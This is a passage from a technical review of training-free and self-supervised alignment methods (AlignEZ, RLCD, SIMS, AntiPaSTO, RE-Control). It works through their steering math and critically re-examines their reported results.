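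Finding the whole direction takes more pairs than finding the sign, because a hidden state has thousands of other coordinates. Say there are 4,095 of them, each varying at random from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their squared contributions to the mean add up to about $41/N$, and the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 41/N}}.$$

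This gives 0.30 for 100 pairs, 0.70 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 10,000. With perfect labels, the 0.2 becomes 1, and 400 pairs are enough to reach 0.95. So labels that are 60% correct are usable, but reaching the same value takes 25 times as many pairs.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and it fails when they share a cause. Suppose the "helpful" assistant adds a safety warning to 80% of its answers and the "harmful" one to 20%. If the mean difference also contains 0.2 units of quality, its 0.6 units of caution turn it 72 degrees away from the quality direction we wanted. Adding more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its direction. The odd traits make this a real concern, because the model brought in ethics and safety even for arithmetic and writing tasks. Fine-tuning has the same weakness. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SERA*, warn that DPO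 and similar methods, trained on a fixed set of pairs, pick up spurious correlations in the data.

All this applies to methods that average the differences between answers, such as contrastive activation addition. AlignEZ uses SVD, which ignores the sign of each difference, so mislabelling which answer in a pair is better doesn't change the alignment subspace. The subspace captures quality only if quality is among the largest differences between the two answers, which Skywork's percentages don't measure. AlignEZ then has to determine which way along each direction is better when it edits the hidden states.

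### Can such pairs support fine-tuning?

Adila and colleagues found that both quality and diversity fell as the model generated more pairs. They infer that self-generated data suits editing better than DPO, because editing can work with few pairs. The claim about editing is plausible. If the share of correct pairs falls from 65% to 55%, the mean along the true direction falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and an equally accurate estimate needs nine times as many pairs. Pairs that repeat one another also add less information than distinct pairs.

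Several groups have fine-tuned models on self-generated pairs with good results. RLCD is the best-documented example. Yang and colleagues took about 40,000 prompts for each of three tasks, had base LLaMA-7B write one pair per prompt, trained a reward model on the pairs and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with PPO. Human judges compared 200 answers per task on an eight-point scale, converted so that the two models' scores add up to nine. The fine-tuned model scored 6.52 against the original's 2.48 on helpfulness, and 5.44 against 3.56 on harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers in 90.7% of helpfulness comparisons, a net win of 81.4 percentage points. AlignEZ's average net win over its own base models is 7.2 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and prompts differ, but they make it hard to argue that self-generated pairs are too poor for fine-tuning.

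RLCD also did better than context distillation, which trains on the good answers alone. Human judges rated RLCD more helpful (5.73 to 3.27), which suggests that using the bad answers improved helpfulness, but they rated the two methods almost level on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49).

Yang and colleagues used PPO and did not test DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues come closer to the case Adila and colleagues had in mind in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. Their model writes pairs of answers under contrasting prompts and grades them itself. An answer gets a high grade if the model assigns it a much higher probability under the good prompt than under the bad one. DPO then trains the model on the graded pairs. On LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, this way of judging answers worked better than RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the standard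 alternative, in which a language model compares two answers to the same prompt.

Methods in which a model grades its own answers for training are called self-rewarding, and more recent ones add checks on the grades. In Self-Priority Alignment (Huang, Wang and Zhang), the model writes several answers, evaluates and refines them, and removes inconsistent judgements. It then trains on pairs that prioritize trustworthiness over helpfulness. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few human labels and has the model add more. A model trained this way with 3.3% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, did better on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat test than models trained on all the labels.

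So the inference about DPO is too broad. The results probably differ because the variety in the data comes from different sources. RLCD drew its 40,000 prompts from existing collections, so the model had to supply only the answers. A developer who has a few hundred queries and keeps asking for more pairs will run into repetition sooner. For that developer, editing may well be the better use of the data.

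RLCD also shows that a small model can be better at writing a contrasting pair of answers than at judging which one is better. Yang and colleagues made a variant in which the model compared the finished answers and re-labelled each pair, instead of keeping the labels set by the prompts. With pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the original method in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figure was 54.6%, and the re-labelled version won for story outlines.

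### Generating, ranking and steering in cycles

AlignEZ generates its pairs once, from the unedited model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Model Steering*, repeat the process, so that each round's pairs come from the model as already steered. Their method, SIMS, goes through the same steps in every cycle:

1. The steered model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge ranks the answers, which gives a preferred set and a rejected set.
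3. The program runs both sets through the model and records the hidden states.
4. A learning algorithm finds a boundary between the two groups of states and a rotation that carries states to the preferred side.
5. The model with this new edit starts the next cycle.

The judge in the main SIMS experiments is PairRM, a separate reward model, although the paper presents SIMS as free of outside supervision. Only the variant SIMS-PR ("prompt ranking") has the model rank its own answers, by asking it for a leaderboard of what people would prefer, so SIMS-PR is the real test of premise 2. Another variant, SIMS-CS, keeps PairRM as the judge but reuses the prompts on which the best and worst answers were furthest apart.

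The main measure is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B started at 2.86%. SIMS raised it to 11.89% after one cycle and 20.06% after three, where it levelled off. Steering with UltraFeedback's ready-made preference labels reached 18.36%. SIMS-PR did about as well as the version with the outside judge, peaking at 20.42% in the fifth cycle.

These gains are smaller than they look. Zhu and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and several of the sample answers stop in the middle of a list. Without the correction for length, SIMS raised the win rate only from 3.35% to 5.93%. When answers could run to 2,048 tokens, the unsteered model's length-corrected score was 20.63%. SIMS raised it to 26.35% and SIMS-PR to 26.91%, compared with 22.86% for steering with existing labels. A gain of about six points is still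 respectable, and the model's own rankings were about as useful as PairRM's.

Part of the gain at 128 tokens is unrelated to preferences. As a control, Zhu and colleagues assigned answers to the preferred and rejected sets at random, and the corrected score still rose from 2.86% to 6.03%, almost a fifth of the full improvement. Any study that reports a gain from self-generated pairs needs this control, because an edit can evidently raise the judge's scores by changing the style of answers, even if it doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

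More data helped SIMS, which also counts against a general rule that self-generated data gets worse with quantity. SIMS-PR scored 3.32% with 10 prompts and 19.21% with 2,000. Again, the extra data came from new prompts in an existing collection, not from more answers to the same ones. Model size also mattered, since every version scored just 0.92% with a 1-billion-parameter model, whose answers were short, repetitive and too alike to rank. AlignEZ's prompts produced a measurable contrast in a model of that size, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that small models are better at writing contrasts than at judging them.

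Zhu and colleagues call their model Llama 3 8B, but its fluent answers and its ability to rank answers when asked suggest that it had already been instruction-tuned. If so, SIMS is evidence about models already trained as assistants, and AlignEZ and RLCD are still better evidence about base models.

### Pairs without answers

In every method so far, noise enters when the model writes its answers. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) avoids this by training without written answers. Its training data are 800 pairs of prompts made from a template, identical except that one tells the model it is honest and the other that it is dishonest. The method records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything. About 95% of the two states is the same. If the model would say "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other, some of the information behind that choice should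 be in the remaining difference, $d = h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{dishonest}}$.

Clark doesn't add $d$ to the hidden states directly. AntiPaSTO trains a small adapter that rotates and rescales parts of the model's weight matrices, with a dial that can be set to +1 or −1. Let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes that the two settings make to the difference between the paired states. Training pushes the product

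$$\cos(\delta_+, d)\times\cos(\delta_-, d)$$

towards −1, so that the two settings move the states in opposite directions along $d$. A second term limits how far the probabilities of the next token may shift, which keeps the text coherent. A third requires the model's preferences to move in opposite directions at the two settings. Training takes about an hour on one A100 GPU.

Clark tested AntiPaSTO on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. The metric, Steering F1, rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip the wrong way or when answers to unrelated questions change. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, prompts written by a stronger model scored 13.0, and adding a fixed vector to the hidden states scored 0.

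The edit flipped 29.9% of the target answers, but it also flipped 47.0% of the answers to 40 control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 13.4% for plain prompting. The advantage over prompting shrank on larger models. Gemma-3-4B scored 5.5 with the default settings, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 9.4 after a search for better ones. The method has no built-in way to determine which setting means "honest", so Clark then assigns the signs by hand using a small validation set.

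Safety training can make a finished assistant refuse to play the bad role, and then the worse half of the pair is missing. Prompts without answers avoid this problem, which the other methods will face. When Clark told OLMo-3-7B-Think to be honest and then to be dishonest, it averaged −0.4 on the honesty questions both times. With the adapter, the score ranged from −0.2 to +0.6.

Honesty is much narrower than general preference. Clark also trained adapters for five other values and beat both kinds of prompting on four of them, including friendliness and responsibility. For friendliness, however, the variation between training runs was larger than the score. These results don't show that the single word "helpful" would capture what people want from an answer.

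### The circularity objection

All of these methods depend on what the model associates with a word or a role. When AlignEZ prompts the model for a helpful answer, the answer reflects the model's associations with "helpful", and so does the direction that AlignEZ then finds. If people mean something else by the word, the edit makes the model more like its own stereotype of a good assistant. Generating more pairs can't correct this, because the same model writes them all.

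The usual defence of self-generated pairs is that the model learned its associations from human writing, so they should roughly match human usage. Yang and colleagues' results allow a test of this, because they compared the choices of a reward model trained on RLCD's self-generated pairs with 2,000 human judgements for each task. With pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model, the choices matched the human judgements 64.4% of the time on helpfulness but only 52.4% on harmlessness. With pairs from the 30-billion-parameter model, they matched 66.7% and 55.9% of the time. On helpfulness, that is slightly better than Kirin's linear probe did on similar conversations, although the probe was trained on human labels. So agreement on helpfulness is about as good as one could hope for with such noisy judgements, while agreement on harmlessness is close to the 50% expected by chance, at least on the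 cases that labellers had to decide.

Even so, human judges found RLCD's fine-tuned model less harmful than the original. Both results can hold because many of the human-labelled pairs are close calls, and a reward model can fail on those and still distinguish a refusal to smear someone from an offer to help do it. The circularity is therefore less of a problem when the aim is to move a base model away from plainly bad answers than when it is to determine which of two decent answers people would prefer.

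The objection is more troubling when applied to the tests. Skywork checked AlignEZ's pairs, and GPT-4 judged its answers. PairRM ranked most of the answers in SIMS, and GPT-4o judged the results. If all these models share an association, such as one between thoroughness and helpfulness, their agreement is weak evidence of what people prefer. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, base LLaMA-7B replied "An alkaline battery", while the RLCD model wrote a long paragraph. Most people would probably prefer the paragraph, but a model that had only learned to treat longer answers as more helpful would have written it too. Model judges also sometimes disagree with people. When the 30-billion-parameter model supplied the pairs, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's story outlines to RLCD's in 64.1% of comparisons, whereas the human judges slightly preferred RLCD's.

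A few human labels can partly remove this circularity. By the earlier calculation, about 100 judgements that are each 60% reliable are enough to tell which way along a known direction people prefer. Clark's validation set serves this purpose, and Kim and colleagues' 3.3% of labels does rather more. But labels added at the end can only choose among the differences that the pairs contain. If a model has learned a common medical myth, its good-assistant and bad-assistant answers may both repeat it. The myth then cancels in the subtraction, so no direction found from those pairs will steer the model away from it.

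## Editing an alignment subspace with no training: AlignEZ

AlignEZ finds directions in self-generated pairs and decides how to move hidden states along them. In *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) used one helpful direction and one harmful direction, and trained a small probe to find the harmful one. Their revised version, *Alignment, Simplified*, replaces both directions with an alignment subspace and trains nothing.

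### From pairs to an edit

Adila and colleagues have the model write its pairs for the same queries that it will later answer. The subspace therefore fits those queries, and a different task calls for new pairs. For each of the $K$ pairs, the program takes the embedding of the better answer at layer $l$, written $\Phi_l(p_i^+)$, and subtracts the embedding of the worse one. The differences form the rows of a matrix, which SVD factorises:

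$$H_l = \begin{bmatrix} \Phi_l(p_1^{+}) - \Phi_l(p_1^{-}) \\ \vdots \\ \Phi_l(p_K^{+}) - \Phi_l(p_K^{-}) \end{bmatrix} = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the singular vectors, each written $\theta$. They have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and together make up the alignment subspace.

The published formula has this matrix transposed, with one column per pair. With 100 pairs, the directions would have 100 entries each and couldn't be multiplied with a hidden state of 4,096 entries. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the June 2024 paper had the rows and columns the right way round.

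As described in its paper, AlignEZ keeps every singular vector and weights them all equally. The subspace can therefore include quality even if quality isn't one of the largest differences between the answers, but it can also include length, formality and accidental differences. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful side effects of steering, instead keeps only the top few directions. It weights each by the share of the variation it explains, adds them and scales the sum to the length of the mean difference.

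AlignEZ makes its selection by comparing the directions with the query. For a query $q$, it keeps

$$\Theta_l(q) = \{\theta : \cos(\Phi_l(q), \theta) \le 0\}.$$

Adila and colleagues explain that this leaves out directions which the query's embedding already represents well, so that no single direction dominates the edit.

While the model writes its answer, the program changes the output $x$ of the feed-forward block, once for each direction it kept:

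$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)\,\theta.$$

Here $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ is the component of $x$ along $\theta$. To add a direction, AlignEZ sets $\alpha = 1$ and uses $\tanh$ for $\sigma$, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. One direction can then move $x$ by at most one unit, and a component close to zero roughly doubles. To remove a direction, it sets $\alpha = -1$ and uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This removes a positive component and leaves a negative one unchanged. Moving along one singular vector doesn't change the component along another, so the order of the edits doesn't matter. The program scores every layer but edits only five.

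### One edit by hand

The four pairs in the earlier example had the differences (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), where the coordinates are clarity, length and formality. Their singular vectors lie along the three axes. Suppose the SVD routine returns (0, 1, 0) for length, (1, 0, 0) for clarity and (0, 0, −1) for formality, and the query's embedding is (−1, 2, 1). Its dot products with the three vectors are 2, −1 and −1, so the program drops length and keeps clarity and formality.

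Suppose $x$ is (−2, 1, 0.5) partway through the answer. The component along the clarity vector is −2, and $\tanh(-2)$ is about −0.96, so clarity falls from −2 to −2.96. The component along the formality vector is −0.5, and $\tanh(-0.5)$ is about −0.46. Adding −0.46 times (0, 0, −1) raises formality from 0.5 to 0.96. The edited vector is (−2.96, 1, 0.96).

The edit made this state less clear, even though the better answer was the clearer one in all four pairs. This happened because the $\tanh$ edit enlarges whatever component is already there, whether positive or negative. If clarity had started at +2, the same edit would have raised it to +2.96.

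### Which side is the helpful one?

SVD doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Even in the ideal case that Im and Li consider, where every better answer differs from its worse partner by the same vector, SVD could return that vector's direction or its opposite.

The $\tanh$ edit itself is the same either way. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ reverses two signs, and they cancel:

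$$\tanh(\langle x,-\theta\rangle)\,(-\theta) = \tanh(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta.$$

The selection step, however, depends on the sign. If the routine had returned (−1, 0, 0) for clarity, its product with the query's embedding would have been +1, and the program would have dropped clarity instead of editing it. In the formulas as printed, then, an arbitrary sign determines whether the program edits a direction. Reversing every sign would swap the edited and dropped directions. The sign also affects removal with ReLU, which deletes the −2 and leaves the +2 when the vector is reversed.

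Such reversals happen in ordinary software. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix, and three of the four pairs of singular vectors came out with opposite signs. One of the routines has a random component, so its signs can also change from run to run.

Adila and colleagues give no rule for the signs in the paper's main text or appendix, and their blog post lists the code as "coming soon". A rule would be easy to add. The steering library described in *EasySteer* (2025) projects the hidden states of both groups onto the direction and reverses it if the negative group has the higher average. Bro and colleagues choose the sign of each singular vector so that it points the same way as most of the data, weighting each row by the square of its projection. The two rules can disagree.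 If three pairs have a projection of +1 and a fourth has −2, the average is +0.25, but the signed squares add up to −1. Neither rule settles the sign for length in the worked example, where the projections are +3, −3, 0 and 0, and neither should, because those pairs contain no evidence about which length people prefer.

Correcting the signs alone would not fix the method, and could make it worse. Suppose every $\theta$ points towards the better answers. The selection step then sensibly keeps the directions along which the query's embedding is on the worse side. But if the answer's hidden states are also on that side, the $\tanh$ edit pushes them further from the better answers. An edit that always moves towards $\theta$, such as $x + \tanh(|\langle x,\theta\rangle|)\,\theta$, would avoid this by changing a component of −2 along $\theta$ to −1.04, for example.

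### What the theorems prove

Adila and colleagues support AlignEZ with two theorems about the model's last layer. They assume that the query's hidden state is a sum of harmful, helpful and benign concepts, each multiplied by a coefficient. Each harmful or helpful concept has an alignment vector, which contains a fixed amount $\gamma$ of that concept and random amounts, with mean zero, of all the others.

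The theorem on removal sets an upper limit on how much of a harmful concept is left, on average, after the edit has projected out the harmful vectors. The limit approaches zero as the noise becomes small compared with $\gamma$. The theorem on addition states that a helpful concept's coefficient grows, on average, by a factor of at least

$$1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + (S+R-1)\,\sigma_a^2 + B\,\sigma_b^2}.$$

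$S$, $R$ and $B$ are the numbers of harmful, helpful and benign concepts. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma_a$ for the harmful and helpful concepts and $\sigma_b$ for the benign ones. Without noise, the factor is 2. According to the appendix, the edits also change the other concepts only slightly if $\sigma_a$ is small.

For example, with $\gamma = 1$, five harmful and five helpful concepts, 100 benign ones, $\sigma_a = 0.1$ and $\sigma_b = 0.05$, the noise terms add up to 0.34. The bounds then guarantee that helpful concepts grow by at least 75% and that at most 38% of a harmful concept is left. With 4,000 benign concepts, which isn't many for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the guaranteed growth drops to 9%. The limit on what is left of a harmful concept rises to ten times the original amount, so it no longer guarantees that harmful concepts shrink.

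The theorems also concern a simpler edit than the revised AlignEZ makes. They use full projections, as the June 2024 version did, instead of $\tanh$ and ReLU. They assume we know which vectors are helpful and which are harmful, although SVD doesn't determine this. The theorem on addition also holds only if the helpful concept's coefficient starts out positive. In the example above, a coefficient of −1 would become −1.75. The theorem therefore proves that the edit strengthens helpful concepts already in the hidden state, but not that it adds missing ones.

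### The main experiment

Adila and colleagues tested AlignEZ on the same four base models and four kinds of task for which they had checked the pairs. They showed GPT-4 the edited and unedited models' answers in random order, and it scored each from 1 to 10. They gave it criteria for each task, such as creativity and depth for writing. They also listed level of detail as a merit and didn't tell GPT-4 to ignore length.

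The same experiment compared AlignEZ with CAA and ITI, which both used human preference labels. In the table below, the averages for CAA and ITI and the last column are calculated from the published win and loss rates.

| Method | Human labels | Average net win (points) | Results with a gain | Ties | Wins when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignEZ | no | 7.2 | 14 of 16 | 39% | 56% |
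| CAA | yes | 7.4 | 9 of 16 | 21% | 55% |
| ITI | yes | 3.6 | 12 of 16 | 21% | 52% |

AlignEZ did about as well as CAA on average, without using labels. It was also much steadier, the advantage Adila and colleagues stress. GPT-4 gave both answers the same score almost twice as often for AlignEZ as for the other methods. These ties account for part of the steadiness, because an edit that often leaves the score unchanged has fewer chances to lower it.

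The test sets were small, with about 44, 77, 71 and 100 prompts for the four tasks, judging from the published percentages. For one model on one task, the standard error of AlignEZ's net win is between 8 and 12 points, which is more than the average gain. The average over all 16 results is more reliable, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so AlignEZ probably improves the scores GPT-4 gives. The differences between the three averages could easily be chance. The number of gains is better evidence of consistency. If every result were a coin toss, 14 or more gains out of 16 would occur about 0.2% of the time, and nine or more about 40%. These estimates treat the results as independent, although the four models answered the same prompts.

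The appendix gives four examples of improvement with Llama 3.1 8B, which are less impressive than one would expect of selected examples. One asks for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct answer is $280, but the unedited model answered $250 and the edited model answered $380. Another is a riddle that asks how many brothers David has if he has three sisters, each with one brother. The answer is none, since David is that one brother. The unedited model answered three, and the edited model said there was not enough information.

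Both versions failed to write a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, but the unedited model went on to call the user a great plumber, a great electrician and much else, while the edited one stopped after a few sentences. The edit clearly succeeded only in the red-teaming example, where the unedited model wrote a Twitter thread claiming that global warming is a hoax, and the edited one declined and described the scientific consensus. In these examples, the edit improved the model's manner and its judgement about what to write, but not its arithmetic or logic.

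Adila and colleagues did find gains in mathematics when they applied AlignEZ to a model already strong at reasoning. Accuracy on benchmarks of multi-step problems rose by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. They suggest that the subspace strengthens step-by-step reasoning and suppresses jumps to an answer, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from noise. On a test of 500 questions, 0.6 points is three questions, while the standard error for a model that gets 80% right is 1.8 points.

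### Steering towards several preferences at once

A subspace should let users mix preferences, for instance by asking for an answer that is mostly harmless and slightly funny. Adila and colleagues tested this with pairs of preferences drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They gave one preference a weight $w$ and the other $1-w$, and raised $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Reward models scored the answers. The scores followed the weights closely when humour was one of the two preferences, but changing the weights had little effect when the pair was helpfulness and harmlessness.

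Adila and colleagues explain that these two preferences are correlated, so raising one while lowering the other produces effects that counteract each other. Simple geometry shows how strong this can be. Let two preference directions have length 1 and cosine $\rho$, and shift the hidden state by $w$ along one and $1-w$ along the other. The total shift along the direction with weight $w$ is

$$w + \rho\,(1-w).$$

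With perpendicular directions, the amount of the quality weighted by $w$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as $w$ does. With a cosine of 0.8, it rises only from 0.82 to 0.98, so the answer gets nearly the full amount of both qualities whatever the weights. This is fine for a developer who wants answers that are both helpful and harmless, but it is a problem when the two conflict, as in a request for dangerous instructions, because the developer then needs to raise one without the other.

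The scoring may have contributed to the result. One reward model produced both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while a separate classifier scored humour. Two scores from the same network could rise and fall together even if the answers changed in only one respect.

Adila and colleagues also steered towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once, and AlignEZ raised all three scores. It scored higher on helpfulness and harmlessness, but not on humour, than an RLHF-trained model that was only prompted to have these traits.

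The close control of humour is hard to reconcile with the sign problem. If more weight on humour reliably makes answers funnier, the program must somehow distinguish the funny side of a direction from the unfunny side. The code may orient the singular vectors by a rule that the paper leaves out. Enlarging the existing component might also be enough for many queries, if the model's hidden states already point towards the better answer. The gains in the main experiment might also come partly from the disturbance itself, since the random control in the SIMS experiments suggested that a moderate disturbance of almost any kind can make a model judge favour the answers.

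Of these explanations, only an oriented edit would directly support premise 4, that moving hidden states along preference directions yields answers people prefer. Running AlignEZ with its directions reversed, and again with random directions, would help tell the explanations apart.

### The June 2024 version

The first version of AlignEZ applied SVD to the embeddings of the better answers alone and used the first singular vector as its helpful direction. But the embeddings of good and bad answers usually share a lot, such as topic and language, and the first singular vector can easily represent that shared part. The revised version works with the differences between the embeddings, which cancels the shared part.

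For the harmful direction, Adila and colleagues used contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without labels. The probe reads one answer's embedding and outputs a probability. If $p$ and $p'$ are its outputs for the two answers in a pair, the loss is

$$\big(p - (1-p')\big)^2 + \min(p, p').$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.1, while one that outputs 0.5 for every answer has a loss of 0.5. Swapping the two answers doesn't change the loss, so mislabelling a pair has no effect on it. Afterwards, the program labels the probe's direction harmful if the probe puts most of the bad answers in class 1. The June version thus had an explicit rule for telling the two sides apart, at least for this direction, but the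 revised paper has no such rule.

The edit first removed the component of $x$ along the harmful direction and then doubled its component along the helpful one:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\langle x,\theta^-\rangle}{\langle \theta^-,\theta^-\rangle}\,\theta^-, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\langle x,\theta^+\rangle}{\langle \theta^+,\theta^+\rangle}\,\theta^+.$$

Removal by projection works whatever the sign of the vector, because both +2 and −2 become 0. Doubling turns −2 into −4, so it has the same weakness as $\tanh$, but without the cap. The program made this edit at every generated token, in the layers with the lowest CCS loss. It sorted the layers by loss and stopped just before the running average rose most steeply, so the number of edited layers could vary.

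Adila and colleagues tested this version on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with six sets of general questions. Their main result was that AlignEZ closed 31.6% of the gap between the base models and their fine-tuned versions. They calculated the share closed for each model and question set by dividing AlignEZ's net win over the base model by the fine-tuned model's net win over it.

That ratio makes little sense when fine-tuning didn't help. In two of the 18 combinations, the fine-tuned model lost to its base model while AlignEZ won, and in a third, both lost. The published table gives an average of 31.6% if the two AlignEZ wins count as 100% and the case where both lost counts as zero. The other 15 ratios average 24.5%. A simpler measure is AlignEZ's average net win (2.4 points) divided by that of the fine-tuned models (about 11 points), which is about 21%. For Llama 2, where fine-tuning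 helped most, AlignEZ closed about 16% of the gap on average.

The same ratio distorts Adila and colleagues' finding that AlignEZ helped more with helpfulness and factuality than with engagement and depth. In net wins, it gained 4.9 points on helpfulness, 3.2 on depth, 1.6 on engagement and only 0.7 on factuality. Factuality looked good on the ratio because fine-tuning had barely improved it either, so even 0.7 points counted as a large share of the gap.

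One experiment fits the idea that AlignEZ works by enlarging components already present in the hidden states. On the Koala prompt set, the edit alone gave Llama 3 a net win of 0.3 points. When both the edited and the unedited model started from a prompt with hand-written examples of good answers, the edit added 6.6 points. Such a prompt should move hidden states to the helpful side, where doubling a component would help. The sample was too small to prove this, but the comparison would be easy to repeat with the revised version.

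The June method aimed to make answers more informative, and Adila and colleagues acknowledged that it would need changes for red-teaming, where a good answer is often a refusal. *Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?* describes a safety version that closed 17% of the gap to fine-tuned models across three datasets. The revised AlignEZ handles both aims by changing the keywords in its prompts. Its main claim is also easier to interpret, because it compares the edited model only with the unedited one.

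Zhang and colleagues kept the older form of the edit for Chameleon, their method for personal preferences, and measured the effect of each half. Mistral 7B Instruct correctly predicted the tag a user would give a film 19.8% of the time. Adding the personal direction raised this to 35.6%, removing the impersonal direction raised it to 34.6%, and doing both raised it to 39.6%. When the model predicted a user's product ratings, each half alone only slightly reduced the average error (from 0.497 to 0.484 with addition and 0.494 with removal), but both together reduced it to 0.407. Chameleon also removes the unwanted component last instead of first, so the final vector has nothing left along the unwanted direction. The order used in June 2024 can put some of that component back if the two directions aren't perpendicular.

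## Edits computed at every token by a value function

A fixed steering vector is most rigid at the last layer. If we ignore the final rescaling, adding the vector there raises or lowers each vocabulary token's score by its own fixed amount, whatever the text so far.

Suppose the edit adds 0.5 to the score of "Sorry" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "Sure", and that these are the only two likely openings. The edit then multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by $e$, about 2.7, whether someone asks how to break into a house or how to bake bread. This would raise a 50% refusal rate on the burglary question to 73%, but it would also raise an 88% rate of wrongly refusing the bread question to 95%. A vector added at an earlier layer has a less rigid effect, because the later layers process it together with the context, but the developer doesn't control how they do so.

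*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RE-Control, which computes a new edit for every token. The method trains a small network to predict how good the finished answer will be, then adjusts the hidden state to raise that prediction.

### Generation as a dynamical system

The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering about steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft. Such a system, called a dynamical system, has a state and a rule that produces the next state from the current one. A controller adds an input at each moment to push the system towards a goal.

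In a language model, the state $s_t$ has two parts. One is the final hidden state of the last token, $o_t$. The other is the cache $c_t$, in which the attention blocks store what they need from earlier tokens. With a control input $u_t$ added to the hidden state, the system is

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(o_t + u_t)\big), \qquad (c_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f(c_t, y_t),$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix, $y_t$ is the token drawn and $f$ is the language model. Kong and colleagues also allow for edits to the cache, but in their experiments they edit only $o_t$. The aim is to choose inputs that maximise

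$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \sum_t \|u_t\|^2 .$$

As in RLHF, the first term is the reward of the finished answer and the second is a penalty for diverging from the original model.

The reward arrives only when the answer ends, so RE-Control, like PPO, needs a value function $V$ to estimate it at earlier tokens. $V$ should satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] \text{ before the end}, \qquad V(s_T) = r(x,y) \text{ at the end}.$$

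If half the likely continuations from some state end with a reward of 8 and half with a reward of 4, the value of that state is 6.

To train $V$, Kong and colleagues had the unedited model write one answer to each training prompt (about 160,000 prompts for HH-RLHF), and a reward model scored the finished answers. The value function is a network with two or three layers that takes $o_t$ as input. It learns to output the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token, to match its own prediction at the next token. Over many passes, information about the reward spreads back from the end of the answer to the beginning.

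While the model writes, the program starts from $u_t = 0$ and takes $n$ steps of gradient ascent before it draws each token:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha\,\nabla V(o_t + u_t).$$

For Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned chat model, the step size $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $n$ was 30. The program keeps the edit small by taking few, small steps rather than by computing the penalty with $\lambda$. Plug and Play Language Models used gradients in a similar way in 2019, but had to send them back through the language model itself. RE-Control sends them only through the value function, which takes far less computation.

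A linear value function would give the same edit in every context, since the gradient of $w\cdot o_t$ is always $w$. RE-Control's edits can vary with context only because its value function is non-linear.

### One edit with numbers

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, $o = (a, b)$, where $a$ measures how dangerous the request looks and $b$ how strongly the model leans towards refusing. Let the unembedding columns be (0, 1) for "Sorry" and (0, −1) for "Sure", so that the difference between their scores is $2b$. Let the value function be

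$$V(o) = -|a-b|,$$

which is highest when the tendency to refuse matches the danger. A network with two hidden units can compute it.

The burglar's request gives the state (2, 0). Its value is −2, and the model opens with "Sorry" 50% of the time. The gradient is (−1, 1), so one step of size 0.5 moves the state to (1.5, 0.5), where the value is −1 and the chance of "Sorry" is 73%. A second step moves it to (1, 1), where the value is 0 and the chance is 88%.

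The baker's request gives the state (0, 1), with a value of −1 and an 88% chance of "Sorry". Here the gradient is (1, −1), and one step moves the state to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the value to 0 and lowers the chance of "Sorry" to 73%. The same value function has made the model more likely to refuse the burglar and less likely to refuse the baker, which no fixed vector at the last layer can do.

The example also shows a weakness of the edit, since half of each movement goes into $a$, which does not affect the choice of token. The edit raises the value partly by making the burglar's request look less dangerous, although the request has not changed. For the baker, the value reaches its maximum while the model still refuses 73% of the time.

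Real value functions can have the same problem, because they learn which hidden states tend to go with high rewards. If conversations about bread usually earn higher rewards than conversations about burglary, $V$ will be higher for states typical of conversations about bread, and its gradient will point partly towards them, but no edit can change what the user asked. So even with a non-linear value function, being able to read a preference from hidden states doesn't guarantee being able to control it.

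### The 2024 results

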